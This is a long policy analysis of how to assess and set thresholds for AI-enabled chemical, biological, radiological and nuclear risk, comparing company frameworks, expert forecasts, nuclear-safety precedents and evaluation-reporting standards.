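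The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and its weapons scientists can compare computer simulations with the records. They can also study many of the components without a nuclear explosion. Their simulations are most reliable for designs close to those already tested, just as a toxicity model is most reliable for compounds similar to those in its data. In both fields, an assessor can ask how much a new design or compound differs from the closest one already tested.

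Biologists also have many measurements, but often not at the level a risk assessor needs. The 217 datasets that Johns Hopkins recommends cover the effects of changes to proteins, but not how a whole organism would spread through a population with its own immunity and behaviour. Natural outbreaks provide some of that information, but only about organisms that already exist. A model could therefore pass every available protein test and still be unreliable about the consequences that matter most.

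### What safe proxies can show

Testing a model's designs for harmless proteins, as a safe proxy, can show whether the designs work outside the computer and how many attempts each success takes. Repeating the tests with skilled and less skilled teams would show who benefits. In 2024 Walsh called for dedicated studies of AI tools on a wide range of tasks that do not involve engineering pathogens, and found such work "noticeably absent".

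As with chatbot benchmarks, a poor result is often more informative than a good one. A model that cannot design simple, well-studied proteins is unlikely to design something much more complicated, unless its developers trained it for a narrow purpose that the test misses.

Even a good score may not reflect biological ability. The 2026 review warns that models can pass some sequence benchmarks by using simple statistical features, such as sequence length. If most of the functional sequences in a test were long and most of the others were short, a program that only counted letters would score well. The assessor can check for this by matching the two groups for length and rerunning the test. Scores can also be inflated when the test questions resemble the training data, or when developers tune a model to the benchmark.

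EBRC sensibly advises prioritizing tests that correlate well with physical results, but researchers can establish that correlation only for things they can safely make. If a benchmark predicts laboratory success for 20 harmless proteins, it reduces the guesswork about a dangerous one, though an assessor still has to judge whether the relationship holds.

### The National Academies' findings of 2025 and later evidence

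In March 2025 the National Academies published an assessment of what biological AI models could do at the time. According to Sundaram's summary, the committee concluded that existing or near-term tools could help design biomolecules, including toxins, but could not modify a known pathogen to make it more harmful or design a new virus. The committee did not know of any datasets that could train models to do this. It also found that AI tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a digital design into something physical.

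Based on these findings, a reviewer in 2025 could have justified rating AI-assisted toxin design higher than AI-assisted pathogen design, even though many policies classify both as "biological".

By September 2026, the committee's conclusion about new viruses was out of date for the simplest ones, but there was no public evidence that it was wrong for viruses that infect people. Researchers had used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. The researchers started from a small, well-known virus, and the results of this kind of work have stayed fairly close to known sequences. According to the 2026 review, AI-generated genomes also did not reproduce some important features of natural ones, and no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests.

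Changes in who can operate the tools may matter just as much. In 2024, EBRC cited a study suggesting that language models did not yet give people much help with specialised biological tools. Since then, Anthropic's Claude has autonomously designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests have confirmed that they work. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, focuses on biological tools that contribute to design or experimental planning, especially when AI agents use them.

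Rating the agent and the tool separately can miss risks from using them together. EBRC warned that two models might each pass a safety evaluation but pose a threat in combination, and the 2026 review recommends testing the complete system, including whether people can interrupt it. A protein design tool may deserve a moderate rating as long as its users need years of training. If a company connects it to an agent that takes instructions in plain English, the assessor has to rate the tool again, even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

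## Setting thresholds and comparing the four kinds of threat

To act on an estimate of risk, a company or government first has to decide how much risk is too much. The US regulator used numbers to do this for nuclear power in 1986. AI companies mostly describe what a dangerous model could do, which leaves more room for argument about whether a particular model qualifies.

### A number for acceptable risk

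In August 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals for nuclear power plants. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the commission set the same limit of 0.1 percent relative to the risk of dying from cancer. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first goal came to

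$$0.0005 \times 0.001 = 0.0000005$$

or 5 in 10 million per year. An operator can compare this with the results of a probabilistic risk assessment and a model of how radioactive material spreads. The calculated risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the operator and the regulator at least disagree about the same quantity.

The commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. The goals are therefore a better precedent for laboratory accidents than for bioterrorism.

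Suppose a government nevertheless copied these thresholds for AI. In a country where infections kill 50,000 people a year, AI could add no more than 0.1 percent, or 50 expected deaths a year. If the main danger is an epidemic that would kill a million people, AI could raise its annual probability by at most 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points. Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic started by a very small group at 0.15 percent a year without the AI capability he was considering. An assessor would have to distinguish 0.150 percent from 0.155 percent, but the reviewers' estimates of this chance varied about a hundredfold.

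The government would also have to decide whether the limit of 50 expected deaths a year applies to each company or to all of them together. The 1986 goals apply to each nuclear plant, and most people do not live near several. But an epidemic can reach anyone, and an attacker can choose among all the available AI models. If ten companies were each allowed 50 expected deaths a year, the total could be 500. Fifty expected deaths a year could also mean 50 deaths every year or a million deaths once in 20,000 years, and a government might accept one and not the other.

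No biological assessment could currently show that a model meets such a goal. Setting a numerical goal is still useful, because whoever sets it has to name the population, the baseline and the share of the total risk that one model may add. Company thresholds usually leave out at least one of these.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none specifically for radiological or nuclear ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers all four threats with one pair of levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines biological and chemical threats and has two levels, High and Critical.

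| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Chemical and biological | All four | Biological and chemical |
| Lower level | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use non-novel weapons | Model helps actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of "significant but not severe" harm | High: the company withholds the model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
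| Upper level | Model can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Model helps the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Critical: safeguards are also necessary during development |
| Left to judgement | "Significantly", "strong argument" | "Material", "severe", "acceptable" | "Sufficiently" |

Anthropic defines its terms most fully, at least for novel weapons. The harm has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, where such a team would need experts who number in the hundreds worldwide. An outsider could use these definitions to object that a test used the wrong kind of team or the wrong baseline.

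The fixed baseline is especially useful because, as the earlier example of ten successive models showed, a company that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a large total increase in small steps. Google also defines its levels against a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This is reasonable for one release, but if every company reasons this way, no company is responsible for the total increase.

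Anthropic allows a similar argument under tighter conditions. If AI companies together impose a high risk and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other models already exist, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

OpenAI's High level does not specify what share of novices a model must enable to create a threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that it could be 0.01 percent or 100 percent, which among a million novices would mean 100 people or all of them. Righetti's hypothetical threshold, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work, shows that a company could state a figure even if it later had to change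 it.

The companies also keep some discretion over how to test. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious. It still does not specify in detail which tests will decide this. Google uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach its upper level. A model that reaches the upper level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower level but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

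### Anthropic's judgement on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its *System Card* (June 9, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

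CB-2 is about those attackers, so the finding depends on the difference between helping a team and replacing an expert the team would otherwise have to recruit. Suppose a specialist would save a team two years, and the model saves it one. The model has significantly helped, but it has not fully substituted for the specialist. If it saved 20 months, two careful assessors could disagree about whether it was a full substitute.

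Anthropic (2026) also revised the wording of the CB-2 threshold on May 26, two weeks before it published the system card, "to better track the threat model of concern". There may have been a good reason, since a company learns from testing models what it should have asked. But when a definition changes so close to a difficult decision, a reviewer should ask for the result under the old wording as well.

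Anthropic introduced safeguards for both thresholds, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*. In the public version, Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers certain biology questions, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported. These safeguards help explain why Anthropic rated the remaining risk as low even though it found the capability so close to a threshold. The low rating therefore depends on how reliably the safeguards recognise dangerous questions.

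Adding safeguards for a threshold that the model has probably not crossed can be entirely consistent. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed it, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *L* the expected loss that the safeguards would prevent if it has crossed, the company should add them when

$$p \times L > C$$

If the loss is 20 times the cost, the company should act whenever *p* exceeds 5 percent. An assessor who puts *p* at 30 percent could report that the model has probably not crossed the threshold and still recommend the safeguards.

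A yes-or-no verdict does not show this probability. gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring CB-2 biases the verdict toward "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would help. This bias exists if a company has to prove danger before it acts, but the bias would be toward "crossed" if the company had to prove safety. OpenAI took something close to the second approach in cybersecurity in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out capabilities at its Critical level. A reviewer who sees "not crossed" in one company's report and "cannot rule out" in another's should not assume that the first model is safer.

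In September, Anthropic released a successor, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes as an advance in scientific reasoning, among other things. The company again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people tried to use the model for difficult work. The model did not provide good enough strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

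Exercises with human participants are probably better evidence for this threshold than another set of questions, since CB-2 concerns what a team could achieve with the model. But a model's failure to help can also result from how the participants used it. The verdict would be easier to assess if Anthropic published a probability with it, such as 10 or 40 percent. Reviewers could then see whether that probability had changed between June and September.

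### Outside standards for company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent.

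The review counts risk modelling, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, as part of risk identification. The median score for risk identification was 16 percent, and a company that combined the best practices would have scored 47 percent. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17 percent, and combining the best practices would have produced only 39 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

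Stelling and colleagues want companies to start by stating how much risk they will tolerate, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. The company would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. Suppose a company will tolerate 10 expected deaths a year from a model. If tests indicate that the model would add 1,000 without safeguards, the safeguards have to prevent 99 percent of that harm. In biology, the estimate of 1,000 would be very uncertain, but a reviewer could at least see that preventing 90 percent is not enough.

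The review measured whether a document contains certain commitments, not how good they are or whether the company keeps them, so the low scores do not show that the companies' models are dangerous. The scoring also involved judgement. Because the review used the practices of older industries as its standard, it could hardly reward a company for concluding that one of those practices does not work for biology. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and Google has updated its framework, but Google still uses "severe" and "acceptable", the kind of words that the review criticised as too subjective.

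California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that commits to a numerical risk threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises only to keep risk "acceptable," because the vaguer promise is very hard to break.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including CBRN. Signatories must consider accidents as well as attacks, and whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for people who mean harm or significantly increases the damage they could do.

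Signatories have to develop scenarios for this risk, test the model, and estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They also have to define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including one tier that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. These requirements are close to the risk triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, and go further than a capability threshold alone. But the code still lets a company estimate probability and severity in words instead of numbers.

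The EU code puts all four threats in one category without requiring one method for all of them. It may affect how companies group threats. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the EU code and California's law. That document uses the four-threat category, but the older framework that OpenAI still calls its foundation has thresholds only for biological and chemical threats. A reviewer should check whether a company that reports on "CBRN" for legal purposes has any radiological or nuclear threshold.

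### Amazon's criteria for all four threats

Gupta and colleagues tested Amazon's pre-release model with a threshold exceedance framework, which is the most explicit attempt to write down a decision rule in advance. It specifies who may take part, what kind of attack they plan on paper, and how much better the plans must be before the improvement counts. The model met the main test, for material uplift, only in the radiological field.

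The first of three supporting criteria is that experts rate at least 10 percent of the AI-assisted plans as having expert-level instruction. The second is that more than 70 percent of the plans involve at least one piece of technical instruction from the model. Amazon's model exceeded both thresholds in all four fields, so these two criteria did not distinguish between the threats. The third criterion, reliability, compares experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. Gupta and colleagues report overall uplift only if the model meets every criterion.

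| Field | Past plots that led to use of the agent (threshold) | Experts' estimate for AI-assisted plans | Threshold for mass casualties | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 17% (material not recovered after theft) | 8% | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The radiological plans exceeded both limits, the chemical plans exceeded only the mass-casualty limit, and the biological and nuclear plans exceeded neither. But the limits differ so much between threats that they partly determine the result. If Gupta and colleagues had applied the radiological limits of 7 and 2 percent to biology, the biological plans, at 7 and 2.6 percent, would have reached both. The model would still have failed the separate test for material uplift in biology, but its reliability result would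 have looked much more worrying.

It makes sense to use a different limit for each threat, because the aim is to show when AI-assisted plans look more promising than past attempts in the same field. But the historical record is sparse. The chemical limits come from 387 plots, the biological ones from 89, the radiological ones from 42 and the nuclear one from 23 known thefts or transfers. None of the biological plots caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the 4 percent limit on four cases with at least 10. The radiological limit for mass casualties depends on a single case with 50 casualties. A thief who was never discovered would not appear in the nuclear data, so the true success rate could be higher than 17 percent.

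The experts' estimates also fit poorly with the record. In the chemical database, 11 of the 214 plots that led to the use of an agent, about 5 percent, caused at least 100 casualties. For the AI-assisted chemical plans, the experts gave successful delivery and mass casualties the same average probability, 11 percent, as if delivery nearly always led to mass casualties. They may have judged the plans more ambitious than past plots, or they may find it difficult to estimate these probabilities from a written plan.

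The test for material uplift counts an improvement only if it covers at least 10 percent of a measure's scale, so it can miss large relative increases in risk when success is unlikely. A model that raised the chance of success from 2 to 8 percent would quadruple the risk but improve the score by only 6 points on a scale of 100. The test also requires an improvement in both new and revised plans, which reduces false alarms but misses some real effects. Someone who uses a model from the beginning may gain a great deal even if it does not improve plans that other people have already written. In at least one field, the model significantly changed scores for new and revised plans in opposite directions.

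The framework therefore applies the same procedure to all four threats but does not measure them on one scale. The nuclear exercise covered only acquiring and moving material, so it produced no casualty estimate to compare with the others. For the other three, an attack counts as consequential if it is intended to cause at least 100 casualties, which puts a local poisoning in the same class as a pandemic. Gupta and colleagues also excluded people with medium or high expertise because they wanted to know whom a model newly enables, so their study is relevant to a threshold like CB-1 but not to CB-2.

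Writing the rule down in advance was still worthwhile because outsiders can work out what the result would have been under a different rule. Gupta and colleagues expect the limits to need recalibration as models improve, and they recommend evaluating each field independently. A single CBRN verdict on Amazon's model would have been misleading, whether it was "uplift" because of the radiological result or "no uplift" because of the other three. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against Google's upper and lower levels, but both levels cover the whole CBRN group, so a reviewer should ask for a result for each threat.

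### If-then thresholds for biological tools

Company frameworks mainly cover general-purpose models. Many biological tools come from university groups that have no comparable policy, so a government may need its own thresholds for these tools. In 2025 the National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials would watch for datasets that could soon let developers train models with a particular ability. If such data were collected, officials would begin to look for the ability and would respond if it appeared.

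In December 2026, Lee and five co-authors at RAND developed this idea in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They set risk thresholds for several hazardous capabilities and matched them to policy responses, including preparations governments can make before a tool reaches a threshold. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled biotechnology, and that current rules cannot respond to new capabilities in near real time. Specialists at the workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured if-then thresholds with predefined responses, and wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators.

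An if-then rule is more practical than a safety goal copied from nuclear power because it does not need an estimate of expected deaths. For example, officials could agree that an independent panel will review a tool within 30 days if its designs for harmless enzymes work in more than 20 percent of attempts. A laboratory can measure the success rate safely, and everyone knows in advance which results will lead to a review. The 20 percent threshold is a judgement, but officials can change it openly if the reviews find nothing of concern.

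The response also has to be possible when the threshold is crossed. Restricting access comes too late for a tool that is already fully open source, as most of the tools of greatest concern in RAND's earlier index were. For such tools, the trigger would have to come before release, or someone else would have to act, such as the companies that make DNA to order. An if-then rule also covers only the abilities its writers thought of, much as a pathogen list covers only known organisms.

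### Should the four threats share one scale?

Governments pay for defences against all four threats from limited budgets, so they have a practical reason to put the threats on one scale. If officials assess chemical risk in injuries, nuclear risk in expected deaths and biological risk as "high", they cannot tell where another $100 million would do the most good. Common units also make assumptions easier to see. If a minister learns that one assessment counts only deaths while another includes economic losses, they can ask for both on the same basis.

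Suppose $100 million could prevent either 40 expected deaths a year from chemical attacks (plausible range 20 to 80) or 100 from biological attacks (1 to 5,000). The biological programme would prevent more deaths on average, but its estimate is far less certain, and most of the benefit might come from preventing one very unlikely epidemic. A single ranking would put the biological programme first without showing why. Reporting the averages and ranges in the same unit lets readers compare the programmes and see that the evidence for them is not equally good.

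Expected deaths also give officials little help in choosing what to do. Guards and inspectors can reduce access to radioactive sources, while vaccines and early detection can limit an epidemic after it has begun. Two threats with the same number of expected deaths may need different controls, and one may be much cheaper to reduce. Officials should therefore compare how much each programme would lower the risk, rather than divide the money according to the size of the risk.

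In 2007 President George W. Bush ordered an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A National Research Council committee was already reviewing Homeland Security's method for assessing bioterrorism risk, including whether it could also be used for chemical and radioactive threats. In 2008 the committee advised against extending the method to these "qualitatively different" threats, partly because it had not yet worked for biological ones. This advice therefore does not rule out adapting a sound biological model.

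The committee supported comparing the threats. It thought each might need its own model, but that officials could put the results on a common consequence scale and use it to judge strategies covering all kinds of terrorism. It expected some sense of the size of the probabilities and consequences, not precise absolute figures. This approach is the best answer to the arguments on both sides because it keeps the comparison officials need to set budgets, while allowing an epidemic model for contagious agents and a plume model for chemicals. It does not solve the problem of estimating likelihood, and an unreliable estimate for any one threat makes comparisons on the common scale less reliable.

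Homeland Security later produced assessments that combined the different threats. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the department's CBRN assessments in 2012 and found that some response plans drew on them more than others. Planners had no specific guidance on when and how to use the assessments in preparing for an attack, and GAO recommended that the department write some. A common scale can help officials choose between programmes only if someone has decided which choices it should inform.

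## Checking whether an assessment can be trusted

Comparing an estimate with a threshold is useful only if the estimate is sound. In the chemical and nuclear industries, engineers eventually discover a bad estimate when pumps fail or plants leak more often than predicted. Assessors of biological risk have much less experience to learn from, so reviewers have to examine how experts arrived at their numbers and whether the AI company has reported its tests in enough detail for others to check them.

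### What each field can check itself against

Reactor engineers can check their estimates for individual parts, such as backup generators, against test records. Estimates for whole accidents are harder to check, and even a rough check has taken decades of reactor operation. The Rasmussen report estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This comparison is unfair to the report because it studied two American plants, and because a single tsunami caused three of the five failures.

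Chemical plants leak, burn and explode often enough for analysts to calculate accident rates for common types of equipment. American plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals must give the regulator a five-year accident history, and the European Union collects reports of major accidents from its members. For radioactive material, states have voluntarily reported more than 4,000 incidents to an IAEA database since 1993, including losses and thefts. These reports help analysts estimate how often material goes missing, but very few help them estimate how often someone then uses it to hurt people.

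Biologists have plenty of data on natural outbreaks, which they can use to test epidemic models. They have much less data on serious laboratory accidents. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list an anthrax release from a Soviet military facility in 1979 that killed at least 64 people, a SARS outbreak in 2004 that began with two researchers in Beijing, and incidents in 2014 that exposed dozens of American government staff to live anthrax. There is even less data on attacks, and states have hidden some of the evidence. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme that outsiders learned about only in the 1990s.

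Investigators may also disagree about what caused an event. Scientists still debate whether COVID-19 began with natural transmission from animals or with a research accident. The modern record therefore contains either one research accident that killed millions of people or none, and any rate calculated from it depends heavily on which is correct. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had to allow for this kind of uncertainty when it asked forecasters whether human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030. It accepts a finding that bioengineering was "highly likely" to be the cause, because forensic evidence may never be conclusive, and it excludes any findings about the origins of COVID-19.

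The historical record is compatible with at least two explanations for why biological attacks are rare. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* and concluded that biological weapons are difficult to make. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues emphasise motive, since the states most able to make such weapons have mostly chosen not to use them. An AI model that removed the difficulty could sharply increase the number of attacks if difficulty is the main reason they are rare, but it would matter less if few people want to attack.

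### What fifty quiet years can show

Suppose one expert thinks the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 100 each year, and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000. Fifty years then pass without an attack. If the chance stays the same every year, the probability of such a quiet period is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$$

The quiet years so far should surprise neither expert. A reviewer who first thought them equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only 61 to 39. The evidence would favour the second by 20 to 1 only after about 330 quiet years in total.

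A single attack would be more informative, but governments want to know which expert is right before one happens. The first expert gave a 39 percent chance of at least one attack in fifty years and the second gave about 5 percent, so an attack in that period is about 8 times as likely if the first expert is right.

Engineers can learn from periods without accidents much faster, because a fleet of 400 similar reactors accumulates 330 reactor-years in ten months, whereas we can observe epidemics in only one world. The chance of an attack is also unlikely to stay constant for 330 years, or even for five, because companies release new AI models every few months.

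### Asking experts for probabilities

When data are missing, assessors often use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining specialists' judgements. The nuclear industry also relies on it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version for language models. Each expert gives a best guess and a range for every quantity, using a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts take part in a Delphi study, in which participants usually answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

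Even a good procedure for eliciting expert judgment cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, notes that few people understand both AI development and the field at risk, that elicitation is expensive, and that different groups of experts give different answers. The experts' calibration is also hard to check. We can test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days when she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, but we don't have the hundreds of comparable years needed to test a forecast of a 0.3 percent annual chance of an epidemic in the same way.

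Some workshop participants wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for the experts, because a few studies have found that simulated experts give estimates close to human ones. Others were concerned about the lack of evidence for this approach. Agreement with human experts is a weak test because the human estimates may be wrong.

Forecasters' track records on other questions help somewhat in judging whether to trust their assessments. A 2022 forecasting tournament included about 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats their forecasts as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe, but acknowledges that the two groups disagreed substantially. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on short-term questions, and nobody knows how well that skill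 carries over to rare catastrophes.

### The Belfer Center's scenarios

In January 2026, the Belfer Center team asked senior scientists, security officials and biosecurity specialists for reasonable worst-case scenarios involving AI and biotechnology, and received more than forty. The team merged similar scenarios into a shortlist. The experts assessed each scenario's probability by 2030 if nobody took further action, and its human, economic, environmental, political and geopolitical impact.

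This is a good way to find scenarios missing from a risk assessment, which Kaplan and Garrick would have put in the row marked "other". Harm to people ranged from tens of casualties to the scale of a civilisation. Several scenarios would cause panic and destroy trust in institutions regardless of how many people they injured.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about likelihood. The organisers asked for worst cases, so the share of submissions that involve a pandemic does not indicate what share of real attacks would cause one. Experts may also submit similar scenarios because they have read the same papers. The three scenarios that the report describes at length are composites, which the team chose partly to cover a range of attackers and types of harm. Each extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues caution that the scenarios are not predictions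 and are limited to what experts can imagine today.

Their report also shows why a reviewer should check the original studies. It repeats the claim that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate at computer-based biology tasks, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. It also attributes what appears to be the ten-person Los Alamos trial to Lawrence Livermore, a different national laboratory.

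### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants gave numerical probabilities for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and estimated how the risk would change if language models acquired various abilities.

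| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with stronger AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Fifty years without an event would not settle which of the first two estimates was right. The chance of going that long without one is 86 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and 47 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

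One forecast in the study could be checked almost immediately, and it badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

An AI passing the test does not necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5 percent. The experts may have assumed that a model able to pass would also be very useful to someone in a laboratory. If a model passes but is less useful than that, they could reasonably lower their opinion of the test instead of raising their estimate of the risk. A reviewer should therefore ask experts for a new estimate once a condition has come true.

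The medians also don't show how much people disagree. The institute's chart gives a 95 percent range for each median, but that range only measures how precisely the survey estimated the middle of expert opinion. It could be narrow even if individual experts disagreed widely. A later survey by the institute, reported in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a better idea of the spread. It asked 77 people a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

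### Testing the forecasters

Parry and colleagues also asked these 77 people to predict the result of the 153-person laboratory trial before it was known. This was a rare chance to compare expert judgement about AI and biology with an actual result.

| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
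| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, possibly because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for replacing virologists with superforecasters.

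Experts underestimated how quickly models would improve on a written test, then overestimated how much the models would help people in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as doubling or halving all their estimates, would fix both errors.

After three months, 65 of the 77 participants answered the survey again, knowing the trial result. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates were also closer together, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result. A reviewer cannot tell from the narrower range whether they converged because they had learned something or because they didn't want to be outliers.

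The respondents also made testable predictions. They expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If a repeat found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent. Recording these predictions in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. But a repeat would test only their predictions about laboratory work, and the link from laboratory success to an epidemic would still depend on judgement.

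Righetti's separate estimate of 0.15 percent a year for a very small group of attackers is similar in size to the July 2025 study's estimate, but it adds little independent support because he also co-wrote that study and the two estimates cover different sets of events. Few people publish on this subject, so several papers that agree may provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

### What companies report

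A company could test its model well and still publish too little for others to judge the result. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The EU rules leave companies considerable discretion over all three. GovAI also found that evaluations mostly cover the standard public release and less consistently address trusted access programmes, in which approved users may get a version with fewer restrictions. Outsiders can see little of how companies respond to new evidence of biological risk. One of the paper's nine recommendations is a standard format for reporting uplift.

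*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria, drawn up after consultation with 23 experts, cover details such as how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, which version of the model was tested, and how well people score. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. STREAM grades the reporting and not the test itself, so a company could earn full marks for clearly reporting a poor test.

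*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question or a full description of how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. None specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

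Details missing from a developer's report could change a reader's view of a model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But it had used an easier version of the test, with a single correct choice. When SecureBio later used the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored them on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

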